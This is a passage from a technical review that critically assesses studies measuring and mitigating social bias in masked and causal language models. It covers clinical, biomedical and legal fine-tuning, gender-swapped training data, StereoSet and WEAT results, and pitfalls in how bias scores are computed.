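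This is only a rough check, because the scores average over several words for each sex, but the mismatch is too large and consistent to be explained by rounding. The model may have exaggerated the associations in the notes, or the correction for general tendencies may have worked badly. If the model overestimated the probability of female words whenever the condition was hidden, the female scores would fall on every topic, as they did.

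The scores for different topics give limited support to the idea that the model learned each condition's sex ratio. The correlation between the share of men and the change in score is 0.74, but it drops to 0.31 when HIV is excluded.

Comparing scores with outside statistics is a good general remedy for the base-rate problem. Bartl and colleagues did this for professions and concluded that BERT's associations reflect both the real workforce and stereotypes that go beyond it. For domain fine-tuning, the comparison needs figures for both the new text and the population the model will serve.

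### Performance gaps on 57 prediction tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the clinical model's vectors led to unequal predictions. They froze the model and trained small classifiers on its vectors, along with each patient's age and illness severity scores. They did this for 57 tasks. One was to predict death in hospital, and the other 56 came from running 28 diagnosis tasks twice, once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note.

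They measured three kinds of gap between groups:

- The recall gap is the difference in the share of people with a condition whom the classifier correctly identifies.
- The parity gap is the difference in the share of all patients whom it flags, whether correctly or not.
- The specificity gap is the difference in the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone.

The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a statistically significant gap. The third column gives the number of recall gaps that favoured the group named in the first column.

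| Group compared with others | Recall gaps | Favouring the group | Parity gaps | Specificity gaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 25 | 20 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 17 | 9 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 | 22 | 12 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 | 51 | 48 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 | 31 | 30 |
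| Privately insured patients | 15 | 1 | 41 | 40 |

With 57 tests at the 5% level, about three would be significant by chance, and there were not many more significant recall gaps than that for white and black patients. Many of the gaps for ethnicity and insurance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The evidence that recall favours men is weak, since a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur by chance more than half the time.

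Comparing patients by insurance produced by far the most gaps. But Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who differ from other patients in their illnesses and in how much their doctors write about them. Zhang and colleagues say that separating medical causes from unwanted bias is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

Parity gaps are especially hard to interpret because base rates differ between groups. In the study's data, 38.0% of men and 25.8% of women had coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of 12 points. (The appendix reverses these percentages, but only the order given here matches the overall figure of 32.7% for a group that is 56% men.) Recall is a better measure here because it is calculated only from people who have the condition, and Zhang and colleagues prioritize it.

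They also tried to remove gender from the model's vectors. While training the model on the notes, they trained a second network to predict the patient's gender from the vectors, and adjusted the main model to make this prediction harder. The number of significant recall gaps between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the numbers of significant parity and specificity gaps stayed the same. A new classifier could still recover information about gender from the resulting vectors.

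Unlike the template scores, the gap counts cover only the adapted model. SciBERT's vectors might have produced just as many gaps on the same tasks, so the counts are not evidence that training on the notes made predictions less equal.

### BERT and BioBERT on WEAT

Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, ran ten WEAT tests on BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT. They also introduced a variant, SD-WEAT, that does not require researchers to sort the attribute words into two opposing sets. It works in four steps:

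1. Put all the attribute words, such as the pleasant and unpleasant ones, into one pool.
2. Draw four words at random and divide them into two pairs.
3. Compute the usual effect size with these pairs as the attribute sets.
4. Repeat this 100 times and take the standard deviation of the 100 effect sizes.

If the attribute words separate the two target groups strongly, the effect size should range from large positive to large negative values, depending on which words are in which pair. The table gives both scores for each model.

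| Test | BERT WEAT | BioBERT WEAT | SciBERT WEAT | BERT SD-WEAT | BioBERT SD-WEAT | SciBERT SD-WEAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowers, insects | 0.08 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Instruments, weapons | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Race, first set of names | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Race, second set of names | 0.42 | 1.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
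| Race, second set, shorter attribute lists | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Gender, career and family | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gender, mathematics and arts | −0.63 | −0.36 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Gender, science and arts | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.31 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Mental and physical illness | 1.21 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Young and old people's names | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

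BioBERT's score for race with the shorter lists appears in the paper as .024. This is probably a misprint for 0.24, which fits the reported p-value of 0.25.

Only the BERT and BioBERT columns show the effect of further training. Their average absolute WEAT scores are almost identical, 0.39 and 0.40, but scores on individual tests changed a lot. The first two race scores rose by 0.81 and 0.71. Taken alone, these increases might suggest that training on PubMed abstracts made BERT more racially biased.

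The control tests make that reading doubtful. The score for flowers and insects rose by 0.69 and the score for instruments and weapons fell by 0.74, and training on biomedical abstracts does not obviously explain either change. The second and third race tests use the same names with different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, yet BioBERT scored 1.13 on one and 0.24 on the other. An association between a group and pleasantness in general should not depend this much on which words are used.

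SD-WEAT's p-values, which Gray and colleagues calculated by repeating the procedure with random dictionary words as attributes, support the same conclusion. For the second set of names in BioBERT, the p-value was above 0.99, which means that random words separated the two groups of names more than the pleasant and unpleasant words did. The names' vectors therefore seem to differ in many ways unrelated to pleasantness.

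The illness test covers a biomedical topic, like BioBERT's training text. It measures whether mental illness is more closely associated with words for "temporary" than physical illness is. The WEAT score fell from 1.21 in BERT to 0.01 in BioBERT. Gray and colleagues instead highlight BioBERT's SD-WEAT score of 0.59, the model's only significant one, and suggest that biomedical training may explain it. But BERT's SD-WEAT score was higher, at 1.05, so the further training reduced the score. With only six illnesses in each group, this test can also produce large effect sizes by chance.

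SD-WEAT is a standard deviation, so it is never negative and cannot show whether fine-tuning has reversed an association. But it seems to be steadier than WEAT. When Gray and colleagues trained nine small BERT models on samples of Wikipedia, SD-WEAT scores varied less from model to model.

### StereoSet scores for clinical models

Robinson (2021), in *Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet*, compared BERT with SciBERT and three models trained on clinical notes. The results included:

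| Model | Overall | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 57.3 | 63.1 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| SciBERT | 56.2 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| BioClinicalBERT | 55.5 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 51.9 |
| BioDischargeSummaryBERT | 54.8 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 46.8 |
| CORe-clinical-outcome-BioBERT | 50.5 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |

Robinson concludes that the medical models are generally more biased than BERT and suggests that clinical notes may contain more stereotypes than Wikipedia and books. This conclusion depends on reading the scale as running from 0 (high bias) to 100 (no bias), but the numbers look like StereoSet's stereotype score, for which 50 is neutral. On StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items, Nadeem and colleagues gave BERT a stereotype score of 58.7 and a combined score of 68.6. Robinson's 57.3 is closer to the stereotype score.

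In the table, all four specialist models are closer to neutral than BERT on gender, profession and religion, and about as far from neutral as BERT on race.

That is still not good evidence that clinical notes reduce stereotypes. Robinson does not report the language modelling scores, so we can't rule out that the models just became worse at everyday English. The religion scores are also based on very few items. The percentages are consistent with a set of 79, in which case BERT and BioClinicalBERT differ by only five answers.

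The comparison also uses the wrong starting point. BioClinicalBERT continues from BioBERT, which began as cased BERT, the version that distinguishes capital letters, but Robinson used uncased BERT as the baseline. Felkner and colleagues' results showed that these two versions can score quite differently even before further training.

### Comparing many released models

A larger comparison could in principle average out such accidents. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023) compared 39 masked language models, including models for biomedical text, law and social media. The study measured bias on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and used regression to estimate which of 30 factors best predicted the scores. One factor was whether a model was trained from scratch or from an existing model.

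Continued training had an importance of 0.037 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.001 for StereoSet, on a scale where the importances of all factors add up to 1. By comparison, the number of weights had an importance of 0.297 for CrowS-Pairs, and tokenizer type had an importance of 0.356 for StereoSet. But these figures appear to come only from the 19 general-purpose English models, so they are very weak evidence about adapting a model to medicine or law. Nineteen models are also too few to separate the effects of 30 factors reliably, especially when many of the factors are correlated.

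Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal experiment would change one factor at a time, but they considered the training too expensive. Their collection does include some models that are useful for such comparisons. For example, one Twitter model was trained further from RoBERTa, while another with the same design was trained from scratch on tweets. Only the first can show how training on tweets changes the associations already in RoBERTa.

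### Legal models

*Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models* (Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç, 2024) measures how strongly BERT-based models associate crimes with men or women. Its test combines template sentences with words for crimes in an FBI database. General tests of careers and hobbies might miss these associations, which could matter in a tool that searches or summarises criminal cases.

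Base rates complicate these scores too, since most people arrested for robbery or murder in the United States are men. A model that links robbery with men may be reflecting arrest figures, which depend on policing as well as crime. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside the share of men among defendants in each model's training text.

Each model's origin also needs checking, because a comparison with BERT can show how further training changed bias only if the model started from BERT. The name LEGAL-BERT, for example, covers both models that continue from BERT and models trained from scratch on legal text.

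Bozdağ and colleagues also fine-tuned legal models on text from the European Court of Human Rights to reduce the models' gender bias. They compared each model before and after this fine-tuning. To attribute a reduction in bias to the debiasing method, they would also need a control copy of each model trained on the same text without debiasing.

Bozdağ and colleagues tested the models on LexGLUE, a set of legal classification tasks, to check that they still performed well on legal text. They also proposed subtracting a penalty for gender bias from a model's performance score. Like StereoSet's combined score, the result is less informative than the separate performance and bias scores.

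An earlier thesis, *Analysis of gender bias in legal texts using natural language processing methods* (Sevim, 2023), also measured gender bias in fixed word vectors trained on legal documents and legislation from different countries. These vectors have no earlier general-purpose version, so they cannot show a change from fine-tuning. They are still useful for estimating what associations a legal corpus contains before anyone trains BERT on it.

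The court-opinion models from 2026 would allow a better experiment. Stammbach released the adapted models and describes studying their biases as important future work. Testing ModernBERT and its adapted copy on the same sentences would give a before-and-after comparison, and testing the model trained from scratch would show which associations court opinions can produce without any general text. The tests should cover more than American law, because training on American opinions made the adapted model worse at filling in terms from European human-rights law.

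## Experiments that edit the training text

Court opinions differ from encyclopedia articles in vocabulary, style and subject, as well as in how they describe men and women. If a model's bias score changes after training on court opinions, any of these differences could be the cause. To narrow it down, researchers can change only the words in a text that identify a social group, then train one model on the edited copy and another on the original. Because the two copies match in subject, style and length, a consistent difference between the models must come from the edit.

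Editing the training text also lets researchers test a specific prediction. If they put women into half of the sentences about engineers, they can predict that the link between men and engineering will weaken and that associations the edit did not touch will stay about the same. When they train BERT on unedited hospital notes, they have no firm reason to expect the score for the link between men and mathematics to rise or fall.

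### Swapping men and women in a corpus

The usual edit is counterfactual substitution. A program works through the text with a list of word pairs and turns "the woman cleaned the kitchen" into "the man cleaned the kitchen". How this changes an association depends on how much of the text the program swaps. Suppose that in 100 documents about engineers, 90 mention men and 10 mention women:

- If the program swaps every document, 90 mention women and 10 mention men, so the association is reversed.
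- If it keeps the originals and adds a swapped copy of each, 100 mention men and 100 mention women.
- If it swaps each document with a probability of one half, about 50 mention men and 50 mention women.

The software package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues offers the first two versions. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) introduced the third in *It's All in the Name* because duplicating a corpus gives it strange statistics, such as almost every word occurring an even number of times.

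They also added first names to the swap. Their program pairs 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that are about as common and as specific to one gender. They trained fixed word vectors from scratch on a large news corpus and on edited versions of it. The WEAT effect sizes included:

| Training text | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts | Career and family |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original news | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
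| Original plus copy with gendered words swapped | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Half the documents swapped, including names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 |

Swapping only the gendered words reduced the first two scores and left the career score unchanged. The career score fell only when the program also swapped names. This was expected, because only the career test uses first names. A general loss of detail in the vectors would not produce this pattern.

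The effect was weaker on Wikipedia, where swapping with names reduced the mathematics score from 1.64 to 1.05 and the science score from 1.51 to 1.37. These vectors started with no associations, whereas BERT and GPT-2 already have some from pretraining, and a few thousand edited sentences may not be enough to change them.

### BERT and the gender-swapped GAP corpus

Bartl and colleagues tested this in 2020 with GAP, a set of 4,454 Wikipedia passages containing ambiguous pronouns. They applied the substitution method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, including the name swaps, and trained BERT on the edited passages for three passes.

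The test for this change used five templates, such as "___ works as a ___", filled with 18 words for men and women and 60 professions, giving 5,400 sentences. The professions came from American labour statistics, and 20 are almost entirely female, 20 almost entirely male and 20 about evenly split. The table shows the average log-probability scores, which are positive where the profession made the gendered word more likely.

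| Professions | Words | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly male | Male | 0.16 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Mostly male | Female | −0.83 | 0.13 | +0.96 |
| Balanced | Male | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.01 |
| Balanced | Female | −0.35 | 0.20 | +0.55 |
| Mostly female | Male | −0.68 | −0.14 | +0.55 |
| Mostly female | Female | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

After training, female words had positive scores for all three groups of professions. Scores for male words barely changed for male and balanced professions but rose by 0.55 for female professions. Bartl and colleagues suggest that male words may have a more stable position in BERT, or that the swapped corpus contained slightly more female than male words and names.

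A surplus of female words could raise the female scores for all professions, but it would not explain the whole result. Before training, the male score minus the female score was 0.99 for male professions and −1.18 for female professions. After training, these gaps were 0.08 and −0.50. The difference between the two gaps fell from 2.17 to 0.58, or by almost three quarters. Any change that affects all professions equally, including an error in the prior correction, cancels out of this difference.

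The experiment does not include a BERT model trained on the unedited GAP passages for comparison. GAP's designers balanced male and female pronouns, so the original passages might also have weakened the associations. The 4,454 passages also can't contain many mentions of phlebotomists or roofers. Part of the change could come from BERT learning to rely less on the profession when it fills the blank, which would shrink most of the scores with or without the gender swap.

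#### Why the test fails in German

Bartl and colleagues translated the templates and ran the same test on a German BERT. Before any fine-tuning, the average scores were:

| Professions | Female words | Male words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mostly male | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Balanced | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly female | 2.05 | 1.34 |

The three rows are nearly the same because of German grammar, so the scores provide almost no information about occupational stereotypes. The English word "firefighter" can refer to a man or a woman, but German uses *Feuerwehrmann* for a man and *Feuerwehrfrau* for a woman. Most feminine forms add the ending *-in*, as in *Elektrikerin*, a female electrician. Showing BERT the profession therefore also shows it the gender of the missing word, and it can fill the blank from the noun's ending, however unusual the job is for a woman.

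Female words score higher because the feminine ending is a clearer clue than the unmarked masculine form. Subtracting one group of professions from another works well in English but does not fix the test here. The gap between male and female words differs by only 0.03 between male and female professions, compared with 2.17 in English.

The measurement had failed in German, so Bartl and colleagues did not report scores after fine-tuning. Their result is not evidence that editing the text fails to reduce bias in German. But the edit is harder to make there, since a program that replaces a male word with a female one may also have to change the article, the adjectives and the job title.

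### Gender-balanced news

Sentences that contain both a gendered word and an occupation should have a more direct effect. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) used a list of 60 occupations to collect such sentences from news. For each of three comparisons ("he" and "she", "his" and "her", male and female names), they took a little over 3,000 sentences, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained BERT on both versions for 200 passes.

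Their score, MALoR, compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in $N=51$ templates for each of $M=60$ occupations:

$$\text{MALoR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

A score of 0 means the model gives the two words equal probability for every occupation, and a score of 1 means one word is typically twice as likely as the other. The scores after training are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations.

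| Model and words | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT base, "he" and "she" | 1.27 | 0.08 ± 0.01 |
| BERT base, "his" and "her" | 2.51 | 0.36 ± 0.12 |
| BERT base, names | 1.37 | 0.44 ± 0.07 |
| BERT large, "he" and "she" | 1.98 | 0.15 ± 0.07 |
| BERT large, "his" and "her" | 2.55 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| BERT large, names | 1.82 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |

These drops are far too large to be explained by the random seed. It is less clear that they reflect a loss of stereotypes, because MALoR does not correct for a model's overall preference for one pronoun. A model that assigns "he" twice the probability of "she" for every occupation scores 1, as does a model that favors "he" for half the occupations and "she" for the other half by the same ratio. Training on equal numbers of "he" and "she" could remove an overall preference for "he" without teaching the model anything about occupations. Hossain and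 colleagues could test this by training another copy on balanced sentences that mention no occupation.

The test uses the same 60 occupations that were used to select the training sentences, so the results may not carry over to other jobs. The test templates are new to the model, which makes this a better test than scoring it on its own training sentences. Each comparison also used a separate model, so there is no evidence that balancing "he" and "she" changes the scores for names.

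Replacing words from a list also sometimes produces odd sentences. In one of the study's examples, the program turned "this guy" into "this feminine". A model that trains on enough such sentences may get worse at ordinary English. Hossain and colleagues checked for damage by fine-tuning the models to classify film reviews, and accuracy hardly changed. But that task depends mostly on recognising praise and criticism, so accuracy could hold steady even if the models became less fluent.

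Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, did find such a decline. They trained several models on gender-swapped news commentary, then tried a version in which a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote the swapped sentences with more context. They also removed the 30% of rewritten sentences that the model in training found most ambiguous. On StereoSet's gender items, the results were:

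| Training | BERT stereotype score | BERT language score | GPT-2 stereotype score | GPT-2 language score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Swapped text | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Swapped and rewritten text | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain swapping brought BERT's stereotype score 1.4 points closer to 50, while its language score fell by more than 11 points. A model that guessed at random would score 50 on both. BERT's language score lost over a third of its distance from 50. If the stereotype score had lost the same proportion, it would have fallen to about 56, so the damage to BERT's English is more than enough to explain the fall to 58.55. For GPT-2, the same calculation gives about 59.4, and the actual score was lower.

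Training on the rewritten text reduced the stereotype scores further and preserved most of the language scores, which makes the reduction harder to explain as damage to the model. But Parihar and colleagues did not report a model trained on the original news commentary, so the effect of the news itself is unknown.

Swapping does not always harm a model's English. *Pythia* (2023) compares Pythia models trained on text with swapped pronouns to counterparts trained on the original text. The swap caused no major drop in accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. One possible reason is that the edited sentences were part of a huge and varied pretraining corpus, while Parihar and colleagues trained already pretrained models on one small corpus for dozens of passes.

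### Updating less than 1% of GPT-2

In *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) trained the smallest GPT-2 on 3,680 sentences but left most of its weights unchanged to protect its general English. About a third of the sentences came from WinoBias, a set of sentences that describe professions with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The rest came from CrowS-Pairs, including both the stereotyped and the alternative sentence in each pair.

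Most of the model was frozen, and only selected parts were updated. The smallest selection was the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer. Larger selections added the vectors for word positions and then the vectors for words. The table shows the StereoSet stereotype scores, averaged over ten runs.

| Weights updated | Share of model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
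|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 62.7 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 58.0 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.03% | 60.1 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| Also word positions | 0.66% | 60.3 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 57.9 |
| Also word vectors | 31.68% | 64.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| Also new input and output layers | 32.32% | 66.1 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| Whole model | 100% | 61.5 | 62.5 | 60.9 | 57.3 |

Updating 0.03% of the weights reduced the gender score by 2.6 points and the profession score by 2.7. The overall language modelling score rose from 91.1 to 92.3, perhaps because the training sentences resemble StereoSet's. But the race score rose by 1.4 points, even though the training set included balanced pairs about race. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain that rise, because the standard deviation across ten runs was 0.5 points.

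When Gira and colleagues also updated the word vectors, the gender score rose above its starting point, although the training sentences were the same. Training on balanced text therefore does not guarantee a lower score. However, the rows are not directly comparable, because the two smallest updates ran for six passes at a high learning rate and the others for two passes at lower rates.

Gira and colleagues suggest that the prejudice StereoSet measures lies in a relatively small part of GPT-2. The experiment does not establish this, because layer normalisation affects the signals in every layer, so adjusting it can alter the effect of associations stored anywhere in the model.

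### Wikipedia edited in three ways

The race result raises the question of what editing does to groups other than the intended one. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied this on a much larger scale. They edited English Wikipedia to reduce bias about women, men, Black people, white people, Christians or Muslims, using three methods:

- They removed sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping the target group.
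- They removed every sentence that mentioned the target group.
- They swapped references to the two groups in a category, such as men and women. For race and religion, a language model rewrote the sentences, and experts approved 96 of 100 samples.

The first two methods give six edited corpora each, and the third gives three. Zheng and colleagues used all 15 to train GPT-2 and TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with 14 million weights. They pretrained some models from scratch and trained others further after ordinary pretraining. They did this with all of Wikipedia and with 5% of it, but pretraining GPT-2 from scratch on 5% failed, which left 105 models trained on edited text.

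#### Targeted and untargeted groups

Further training on edited text usually moved the target group's StereoSet score towards 50, the neutral score. For example, when Zheng and colleagues trained TinyBERT on Wikipedia text without stereotypes about women, the score for women fell from 53.1 to 50.2. Scores for other groups sometimes moved away from 50. In the same model, the score for Christians rose from 56.5 to 58.9 and the score for Muslims from 61.0 to 61.5. Swapping mentions of Black and white people moved the score for men from 51.5 to 45.8, which is further from 50.

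The appendix gives separate scores for every group, so it is possible to count how often each kind of movement occurred after further training:

| Model and amount of text | Target closer to 50 | Target further away | Others closer to 50 | Others further away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyBERT, all of Wikipedia | 16 | 1 | 48 | 18 |
| TinyBERT, 5% | 17 | 1 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-2, all of Wikipedia | 16 | 1 | 21 | 39 |
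| GPT-2, 5% | 18 | 0 | 30 | 42 |
| **Total** | 67 | 3 | 134 | 136 |

One target score and 13 others did not change. The count includes one TinyBERT column only once because its figures are identical under two editing methods. The two models' CrowS-Pairs scores differ, so the repetition is probably a copying error.

Scores for the target groups moved in the predicted direction 67 times out of 71. This is the most consistent evidence in this line of research that changing an association in the text changes it in the model. But the effect was small in GPT-2. With all of Wikipedia, target scores moved an average of about 0.7 points towards 50 in GPT-2 and 2.4 in TinyBERT. Swapping references had the largest average effect in both models.

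The other groups' scores moved away from neutral about as often as they moved towards it. Zheng and colleagues describe these side effects as unpredictable and hard to explain by the content of the removed sentences. Chance would also produce an even split if the edits had no effect on the other groups.

Pretraining from scratch led to larger changes. Removing every mention of Christians reduced TinyBERT's score for Christians from 60.2 to 48.1, and removing stereotypes about men raised its score for Black people from 53.2 to 56.5. But a model trained on no text about a group may score near 50 for that group only because it has no information about it. Removing mentions can also push a score well below 50. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained TinyBERT on 5% of Wikipedia without any mention of women, the score for women fell from 51.7 to 41.4.

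#### Was there a model trained on unedited Wikipedia?

The comparisons depend on a baseline labelled "Original", which a table caption describes as the original release of TinyBERT. That description cannot be right for all the StereoSet results, because the baseline's language modelling score is 78.7 in the tables for pretraining on all of Wikipedia but 63.1 in those for pretraining on 5%. The models pretrained on the edited 5% also scored about 63.1, so Zheng and colleagues probably trained a separate baseline on unedited text for each setting. If so, the StereoSet results have the neutral-text control that most studies in this field lack, though the paper does not describe how the baselines were trained.

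TinyBERT's CrowS-Pairs results have no matched control. The baseline scores are 51.2 for gender, 65.2 for race and 46.7 for religion in all four settings. After further training on all of Wikipedia, all 15 edited models had lower race scores and higher religion scores than this baseline, whichever group the edit targeted. The most likely reason is that the edited models share something the baseline lacks, such as the additional training.

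#### What one random seed allows

Zheng and colleagues used the same seed, 42, for every run. This makes the runs repeatable but does not remove chance differences between them. Deleting sentences changes which of the remaining ones share a training step, so two edited corpora produce different sequences of updates even with the same seed.

All the edited models in a setting also share one baseline. If that baseline has an unusually high score for some group, every edit will seem to reduce bias against that group. This may have happened with TinyBERT on 5% of Wikipedia. The baseline score for Black people was 56.1, and all 12 edits aimed at other categories or at white people lowered it. For white people, 11 of the 12 corresponding edits raised the score. There is no obvious reason why removing sentences about Muslims should move these scores in the same directions as removing sentences about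 women.

The effects in several of the paper's main examples are also very small. Removing stereotypes about men raised TinyBERT's score for women by 0.4 points in pretraining and 0.7 in further training, which variation between seeds could easily explain. GPT-2's scores for Christians mostly change in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests that changing one answer moves the score by that much. Zheng and colleagues write that removing stereotypes about women from 5% of Wikipedia worsened TinyBERT's stereotypes about Christians and Muslims, but their table shows both scores falling slightly.

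The general finding about target groups recurs across two models, three methods and two amounts of text, so a single seed is enough to support it. More seeds are needed to establish that editing text about one group harms another particular group. The most likely case of such harm is the effect on men of removing every sentence that mentions women. In GPT-2, the score for men rose from 63.2 to 65.4 when this was done with all of Wikipedia, and from 62.4 to 64.1 with 5% of it. Repeating those runs with several seeds would test whether the effect holds.

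Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of variation between seeds and limit their claims to general trends. They also examined the models' attention for an explanation of the side effects, but found only small changes. If many of the side effects are due to chance, they may have no common mechanism.

#### Larger models

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on Wikipedia text that didn't mention women. Its stereotype score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3. The score for Muslims fell almost as much, from 59.5 to 55.5, while the scores for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. These changes are relative to the original Llama 2, so further training on Wikipedia could itself have caused any of them, including the fall for women.

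Methods that don't change the training text provide better evidence of side effects. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four such methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Two subtract an estimated bias direction from the model's internal vectors, one adds an instruction to the prompt and one edits a few weights. In each test, the researchers targeted gender, race, religion or profession, then computed StereoSet's combined score for all four categories. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, and scores for other categories worsened significantly in 31.5%.

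Only the weight-editing method involves training, so differences between training runs cannot explain most of these side effects. But the combined score includes the language modelling score, which dropped in seven of the ten models, so some of the harm that Chand and colleagues found may be damage to the models' general English rather than an increase in stereotyping.

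## When a score moves but the association may not have

A bias score can move without any change in how the model links people with careers or crimes. The movement can come from damage to the model's general English, a general rearrangement of its vectors, how the score is calculated, or the choice of test sentences and words. A score can also fall while the association survives in a form that the test does not detect.

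### Dividing the gap by the spread

WEAT and SEAT divide the gap between two groups' average associations by the spread across all the target words. If training shrinks the spread proportionally more than the gap, the effect size rises even though the groups' averages move closer together. The table extends the earlier four-word WEAT example with two possible results of training.

| | Names in $X$ | Names in $Y$ | Gap | Spread | $d$ |
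|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.032 | 1.90 |
| After training, first case | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 2.00 |
| After training, second case | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.016 | 1.90 |

In the first case, training removes two thirds of the gap, yet $d$ rises to its maximum because, within each set, the two names now have the same association. In the second case, training halves every association and $d$ stays the same, because shrinking all the associations by the same factor doesn't change it.

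Schröder and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every association does not change $d$, and that $d$ can be 0 even when individual words have strong associations. For example, if the names in $X$ have associations of 0.10 and −0.10, and so do the names in $Y$, the two averages are equal and $d$ is 0.

Schröder and colleagues measured the gender associations of stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, using a shorter and a longer list of jobs. The shorter list separated the two groups more cleanly but gave the lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its size.

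Comparing raw gaps instead of $d$ has its own scaling problem, because the largest association a name can have depends on how far apart the career words and family words are. If training on court opinions brings the two sets closer together, every name's association shrinks, regardless of what the model has learned about men and women. In that case, it helps that $d$ ignores scale.

Schröder and colleagues report this distance for ten models, with values from 0.198 to 5.206. The distance cannot exceed 2 under their definition, so they probably did not scale the vectors to length one before computing it. The proof does not depend on these figures.

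The two ways of scoring can show very different changes in bias. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, compared ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, with a version whose training text included gender-swapped copies of its examples. The raw SEAT score was 88% lower for the gender-swapped version (0.006, compared with 0.051 for the original), but the effect size was only 32% lower (1.170, compared with 1.715) because the spread was about a sixth as large.

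Researchers can detect this by reporting the gap, the spread and the distance between the two attribute sets before and after fine-tuning. If the gap shrinks while the distance stays the same, the names have moved closer together. If both shrink in proportion, the model may just have become worse at distinguishing career words from family words.

### Changes in the shape of the vector space

Cosine similarity works best as a measure of meaning when a model's vectors point in many different directions. In BERT and GPT-2, the vectors lie within a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, took 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs. The average was 0.19 in GloVe, 0.82 in BERT, 0.95 in RoBERTa and 0.997 in GPT-2. Two unrelated words in GPT-2 therefore look almost identical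 by this measure.

A small example shows when such crowding distorts $d$. Suppose each vector has a meaningful part of length 1, plus an extra component of 3 in a direction that has nothing to do with meaning and is the same for every word. If the meaningful parts of two words have a cosine of $c$, their full vectors have a cosine of

$$\frac{c+9}{10}$$

All cosines then lie between 0.8 and 1. Every association is a tenth of what it would be without the extra component, so $d$ is unaffected. But if training doubles the extra component for the male names alone, their associations shrink by roughly another half while those of the female names stay the same. This changes $d$, even though the meaningful part of each word's vector is the same as before.

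#### Correcting for the cone

Ono and colleagues correct for this with whitening, which subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

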